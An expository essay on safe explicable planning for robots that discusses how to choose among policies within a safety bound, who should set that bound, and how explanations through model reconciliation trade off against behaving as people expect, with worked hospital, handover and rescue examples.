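*Explicable Policy Search via Preference-Based Learning under Human Biases*, an earlier paper on this approach, warns that people's biases can skew their feedback and lead a learning robot away from what its designers built it to do. As in safe explicable planning, such errors make the robot's behaviour less like what people expect but don't loosen the safety limits, which the designer sets without using feedback.

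### Later work and newer optimisers

The paper first appeared as a preprint in March 2025. The later version includes thanks to anonymous reviewers but does not name a journal or conference. A staff profile at Arizona State University, where the researchers work, lists a project called "Safe Explicable Planning Using Linear Programming". The listing gives no details, but a linear programme would suit the surrogate reward, which removes the second set of transition probabilities.

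Because the problem is now a constrained MDP, a designer can replace CPO without changing anything else, but the replacement has to handle at least two limits, which will often conflict. One candidate is the method of Mestres and colleagues (2026), which limits the probability of harm instead of its expected amount. Another is *SHAPO* (Mani and colleagues, 2026), whose updates give more influence to rare unsafe actions and less to actions that are already safe. This makes a robot more cautious where it has explored little, which would help most early in training, when the robot knows least about its surroundings. Mani and colleagues report better safety and task performance than existing methods on several continuous-control tasks.

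A better optimiser would still need the designer to define the safety costs. RLLAB's *Our paper on safe imitation learning is accepted* (2026) describes SafeIL, which estimates both the reward and the safety costs from data, because a good cost function is as hard to write as a good reward function. For safe explicable behaviour, the data would have to come from people who understand the hazards. If the designer learned the costs from the PointGoal user, who doesn't know that the hazard zones are dangerous, the robot would have no reason to avoid them.

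## Choosing among acceptable policies, or explaining instead

Training produces one policy, but the exact search can return many, so someone has to choose which one the robot will follow. Hanni and colleagues suggest choosing by the user's preferences or by a measure specific to the task.

The robot can sometimes avoid the trade-off by explaining. If it corrects the mistaken belief behind a person's expectation, the person may come to expect the policy that is best in the robot's model.

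### Rules for picking one policy

In the cliff worlds, Hanni and colleagues gave higher scores to simpler behaviour, such as routes with fewer turns. In the small world at δ = 0.90, this rule picked the policy that scores 37.1 in the human's model from the starting corner. A designer would have picked the same policy by comparing scores from that corner, or by comparing average scores over all 16 squares, which are 69.6 for this policy and 68.7 and 65.4 for the other two.

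They won't always agree, because neither model includes the number of turns. If the observer expects few turns, the designer would do better to add a penalty for turning to the human's model, so that the planner accounts for it from the start.

For the cave, the researchers went by the greatest average distance from the wumpus, which assumes that distance measures danger and that the average distance is the one that matters. Suppose a hospital robot carries linen past a patient's drip stand, and three policies remain, all within the safety bound:

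| Route | Turns | Average distance from the stand | Closest distance | Chance of knocking it over | Time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direct | 2 | 2.0 m | 1.0 m | 1 in 1,000 | 60 s |
| Far side | 6 | 3.5 m | 0.3 m | 1 in 200 | 65 s |
| Wide curve | 4 | 2.5 m | 1.5 m | 1 in 5,000 | 70 s |

The rule of fewest turns selects the direct route. The rule of greatest average distance selects the far side, because the robot stays well away for most of the trip. That route is still the most dangerous of the three, because the robot then passes very close to the stand.

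Eastwood, Alexander and Kelly (2016), in *Safe Multi-objective Planning with a Posteriori Preferences*, argue that a planner cannot average out safety risk, or merge it with other objectives, without losing information. Their planner searches a tree of possible action sequences by simulating them, and tracks risk separately from performance. It chooses among the safe plans it finds using a rule based on the principle that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable". This principle comes from British safety law, and requires whoever creates a risk to reduce it unless the cost would be grossly out of proportion to the benefit.

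Switching from the direct route to the wide curve adds ten seconds to each trip and prevents one accident in every 1,250 trips, which is about three and a half hours of robot time for each accident prevented. Few hospitals would call that grossly disproportionate, so the principle favours the wide curve. To apply the principle, the designer needs the chance of harm under each policy. Safe explicable planning doesn't report it, but the designer could estimate it by simulating the policies in the robot's model.

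Another option is to optimise the objectives in strict order with some slack, as in the method of Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib. The planner optimises the first objective, then optimises the second among the policies close enough to optimal on the first, and so on. Safe explicable planning already resembles this, with the robot's return first, slack set by δ, and the human's return second.

The designer can add a third and fourth objective to choose within the Pareto set. If the number of turns comes first with a slack of two, the direct route and the wide curve remain, and the wide curve is then better on average distance. With no slack, the choice depends only on the number of turns. Hanni and colleagues say it is unclear how to extend such methods to objectives in different models, but that difficulty applies to searching for policies, and ranking policies already found is easy.

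The most natural way to choose a policy is to ask the user, but nobody will compare 197 policies for the cave. Watanabe and colleagues make the choice easier by letting users compare strategies on two numbers, distance travelled and fit with their preferences.

A designer could also ask the user for a few comparisons and infer their taste from the answers. According to Wilde and colleagues, researchers commonly model people's preferences about robot behaviour as a weighted sum of features. If the features are turns and average distance, no choice of weights would pick the wide curve. It beats the direct route only if avoiding a turn is worth less than 0.25 metres of average distance, and the far side only if avoiding a turn is worth more than 0.5 metres. A user who preferred the wide curve would therefore seem inconsistent, but only because the model leaves out the closest distance.

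### Who sets the bound, and who chooses within it

In the 2024 paper, the designer sets the bound, which makes sense for hazards the user can't see. In the handover example, the person thinks the cup is empty, so she would have no reason to rule out spot A if she set the bound herself. Hanni and colleagues say more generally in their 2025 paper that users may not be AI experts and may misunderstand the task or the results of the robot's actions.

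But the people at the table would get the electric shock, not the designer. A designer under pressure to make the robot productive may set a loose bound or give harm too small a penalty. The people at the table may also know things the designer never put in the model, such as that a child is about to sit down. They can't easily object to the bound either, because they can't tell from δ alone how much harm it allows.

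It would be better to split the decision. The designer and whoever is responsible for safety at the site would ask the people at risk what harm they would accept, then set limits in terms everyone understands, such as spills per thousand tasks. The people who work beside the robot would then choose among the policies that meet those limits, because most of the remaining differences concern comfort and habit, which they know more about than the designer does. The robot's owner would have a say in how much time and energy the robot can use, since the owner pays for both.

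Users shouldn't be able to accept risks on behalf of other people. A passenger can reasonably choose how long a car waits to merge, but not how close it comes to the driver behind. Similarly, the British principle places the duty to reduce risk on the employer, and a worker cannot waive it.

*Robots that Suggest Safe Alternatives* (2024) describes a division of this kind, in which the user sets the goal and the designer's safety analysis limits the options. The robot checks whether it can reach the goal safely and, if it can't, proposes the smallest change that would make the goal safe. If a user asks for the napkin beside her plate, for example, the robot might offer to put it in the nearest spot that the arm can reach without passing the vase.

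### Model reconciliation

Before putting the box at B, the handover robot could take a second or two to say, "The cup is full." The person's model then matches the robot's, so she expects B and no compromise is needed. Without the explanation, the best compromise was spot C, which still had a small chance of tipping the cup.

*Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) turned this idea into a search problem. The robot keeps its optimal plan and looks for changes to the human's model that would make the plan optimal there too. Each change must make her model agree with the robot's, so the robot can't persuade her with a claim that its own model contradicts.

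Their example is a Fetch, a wheeled robot with one arm, which has to move a block to another place. It must tuck in its arm and lower its body before driving, or it may topple over. The human doesn't know this, so tucking seems pointless to her in the plan "pick up, tuck, move, put down". She also doesn't know that tucking the arm lowers the body. But the robot only has to tell her that driving requires a tucked arm, because that alone makes tucking necessary and the plan optimal in her model.

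A robot could instead list every difference between the models. That would always be enough to justify the plan, but the list might be very long. It could also list only the differences that concern the actions in its plan, which is shorter but may omit the difference the person needs to know about. If the person is mistaken about what happens at spot A, an explanation limited to the actions for reaching B would not correct the mistake.

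Chakraborti and colleagues therefore search for the shortest sufficient explanation. Their program starts with the human's model, tries single corrections, then pairs and so on, and checks each time whether the robot's plan is optimal in the corrected model. The explanation can later stop being sufficient if the person learns another true fact that makes a different plan look better. They also define a longer kind of explanation that remains sufficient whatever further corrections the person learns.

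There may be several shortest explanations. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) cites evidence that users value some of them more than others, even when they are equivalent in theory. The method also assumes that the robot knows the human's model and that the person can plan as well as the robot. If she can't work out that a full cup makes B the better spot, telling her that the cup is full won't help.

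Letting the person ask the question avoids some of this. In *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021), she can ask why the robot did not do something else, and the planner adds the alternative as a constraint. To answer "Why not A?", the handover robot would plan again with A as the only option and report the 5 per cent chance of tipping a full cup. Sarwar's *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2025) uses similar comparisons for systems that combine separate steps with continuous change, and extends model reconciliation to tasks that no plan can achieve. A robot under a safety bound would need this last kind of explanation whenever someone asked for behaviour that the bound rules out.

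Explanations can change what people expect even if the disagreement is about aims. A passenger who learns that her car tries to save energy will expect it to wait for a wide gap in the traffic. She may still be annoyed about arriving late, because learning the car's aims doesn't change her own.

### Balancing explanation against explicability

In 2019, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, in *Balancing Explicability and Explanations for Human-Aware Planning*, presented a planner that chooses what to do and what to explain together. It minimises

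|E| + α · (C(π) − C*)

where |E| is the number of facts in the explanation, C(π) is the cost of the robot's plan and C* is the cost of its best plan. With its explanation, the chosen plan must also be optimal in the human's updated model. A high α makes the robot stick to its best plan and explain more. A low α makes it behave more as people expect and explain less.

In their main example, a robot has to take a photograph inside a damaged building for a commander outside, whose map is out of date. Rubble blocks the route the commander expects. The robot can clear some rubble, follow a similar route, and explain only that one passage has closed. Or it can take its best route, through gaps that opened in the collapse, and explain three changes to the map. Even the plan closest to what the commander expects requires some explanation. The same will often be true under a safety bound, when the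 planner has ruled out the behaviour the person expected.

The average figures from their tests show the trade-off:

| Plan | Facts to explain | Cost of the plan |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best for the robot | 2.5 | 5.5 |
| Balanced | 1 | 8.5 |
| Explicable | None | 16 |

If these were the options for a single task, the planner would choose the robot's best plan when α was above 0.5, the explicable plan when α was below about 0.13, and the balanced plan in between. With a low α, the robot would accept a plan with almost three times the cost to avoid mentioning two or three facts. The averages come from different sets of maps, so the thresholds are only an illustration.

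This formula is a weighted sum, so it doesn't limit how much the robot may give up. That weakness led Hanni and colleagues to introduce the safety bound. A designer could use both the formula and the bound by discarding every plan that breaks the bound before applying the formula to the rest. An explanation would then save the robot time and energy, and safety would not depend on α.

The search goes through possible versions of the human's model and solves a new planning problem for each one. An approximate version of the planner took between 1 and 45 seconds when the two models differed in two ways, and between 53 seconds and 93 minutes when they differed in ten. The planner searches before the robot acts, so the person doesn't have to wait after asking a question. Changing α afterwards doesn't require another search.

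The researchers asked 27 participants, mostly men and aged 19 to 31, to play the commander. Each participant saw 12 maps, each with a marked route, and had to decide whether that route was the best available. Participants won 50 points for a correct answer, lost 20 for a wrong one, and lost 5 for each explanation they asked for.

Participants asked for explanations much less often when the route was the best one on their own map. Balanced plans prompted about as many requests as the robot's best plans. The researchers had predicted this, because a balanced plan still looks wrong until the robot explains it. A balanced plan therefore shortens the explanation but doesn't make the person less likely to need one. This comparison used only 54 responses, including 12 to balanced plans and 13 to explicable ones, so it could easily have missed a real difference.

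People were also less consistent than the planner assumes. They asked for an explanation almost a third of the time when the route already matched their map, and failed to ask 20 to 25 per cent of the time when the route differed from it. Participants seemed to fall into two groups, one much more cautious than the other. The researchers say the designer has to set α, but they recommend basing it on the people who will use the robot and learning it from each user. That seems right, as long as a separate limit controls the risk.

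### Robots that accept corrections

All these methods treat the robot's model as correct. In *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics*, Besch, Mai and colleagues (2026) allow for it to be wrong. Their robot is a wheelchair-mounted arm for people with severe motor impairments. The user might ask why it can't grasp the greenish cup. A language model compares the question with the robot's records of known objects, objects in view and possible actions, then gives the reason, for example that the robot hasn't seen a green mug. The robot doesn't need a full model of the user, because the user's question shows where their understanding differs from the robot's.

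The user can then dispute the explanation. If the robot says it can't open a drawer because the drawer is already open, the user can reply that it is closed, and the program changes the robot's record. In tests on a simulated copy of the robot, the explanations were correct every time for missing objects and 79 per cent of the time for unmet conditions. The second figure rose to 92 per cent when the researchers gave the language model a dictionary of unusual names, such as the product name under which the robot had stored a kitchen cabinet. Suggestions for fixing the problem were right 78 per cent of the time.

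The evaluation used only 40 test cases, each run three times. One of the researchers and the language model that had produced the answers both graded them, although their grades agreed closely. Besch and colleagues have not yet tested whether users find the explanations helpful.

Corrections would help with errors in the robot's model, which are the errors that worry a safety engineer most. But if a person can edit that model, her mistaken beliefs can loosen the safety bound, which they normally can't do. Suppose the handover robot says the cup is full and the person, who can't see inside, insists that it is empty. If the robot accepts this, it will put the box at A. The robot should check with its camera before accepting any correction that makes an action look safer, and use the more cautious model if it can't tell whether the correction is right.

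### Limits of explaining

An explanation takes time, which a car merging into fast traffic may not have. When a robot has only a few seconds, it can use them better by saying the most useful thing first. In *Informative Communication of Robot Plans*, Persiani and Hellström (2025) have the robot state the actions that best distinguish its real plan from the others the listener considers possible. These actions usually come near the end of the plan. For example, their warehouse robot says that it will grab a red circle, rather than opening with "I will navigate to the central corridor".

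Ten participants tried to identify which of three goals the robot had. After hearing a fifth of the plan, or about two sentences, they were right 85 per cent of the time. They needed about half the plan to be as accurate when the robot described it backwards, and almost all of it when the robot started at the beginning. The study was small, and the participants had nothing else to do while they listened. Knowing what the robot will do is different from knowing why, but it may be enough for someone who only needs to keep out of the way.

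A rescue commander's attention is also limited, which is one reason Chakraborti and colleagues count the facts in an explanation. They suggest that after a software update, a robot could keep to most of its old behaviour and reveal its new abilities a few at a time to avoid alarming people.

It is much easier for a robot to explain its behaviour to one person than to everyone on a street. A car can tell its passenger why it is waiting, but the cyclist beside it and the driver behind can't hear. So in public places, a robot will have to rely mostly on behaving as people expect.

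An explanation can also persuade someone without making her safer. In an earlier variation of the handover example, putting the box at A had a reward of 30, which made A optimal in the robot's model despite the full cup. Suppose the person knows that the cup is full but thinks the reward is 20, so she expects B. If the robot tells her that the reward is 30, its plan becomes optimal in her model too. The explanation is true and complete by Chakraborti and colleagues' definition, but there is still a 5 per cent chance of a shock.

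Explaining is worse if the robot is wrong about the facts. Suppose the person filled the cup herself, but the robot's camera misreads it as empty. The robot calculates a return of 17 for A and 12.5 for B. With δ = 0.7, B is still feasible, and a safe explicable planner would choose it because she expects the box there. Her knowledge protects her even though the robot doesn't share it. A robot that explains would tell her that the cup is empty and put the box at A. The rule against contradicting the robot's own model doesn't prevent this, because the robot's model contains the error. She is safe only if she trusts her memory over the robot and moves the cup.
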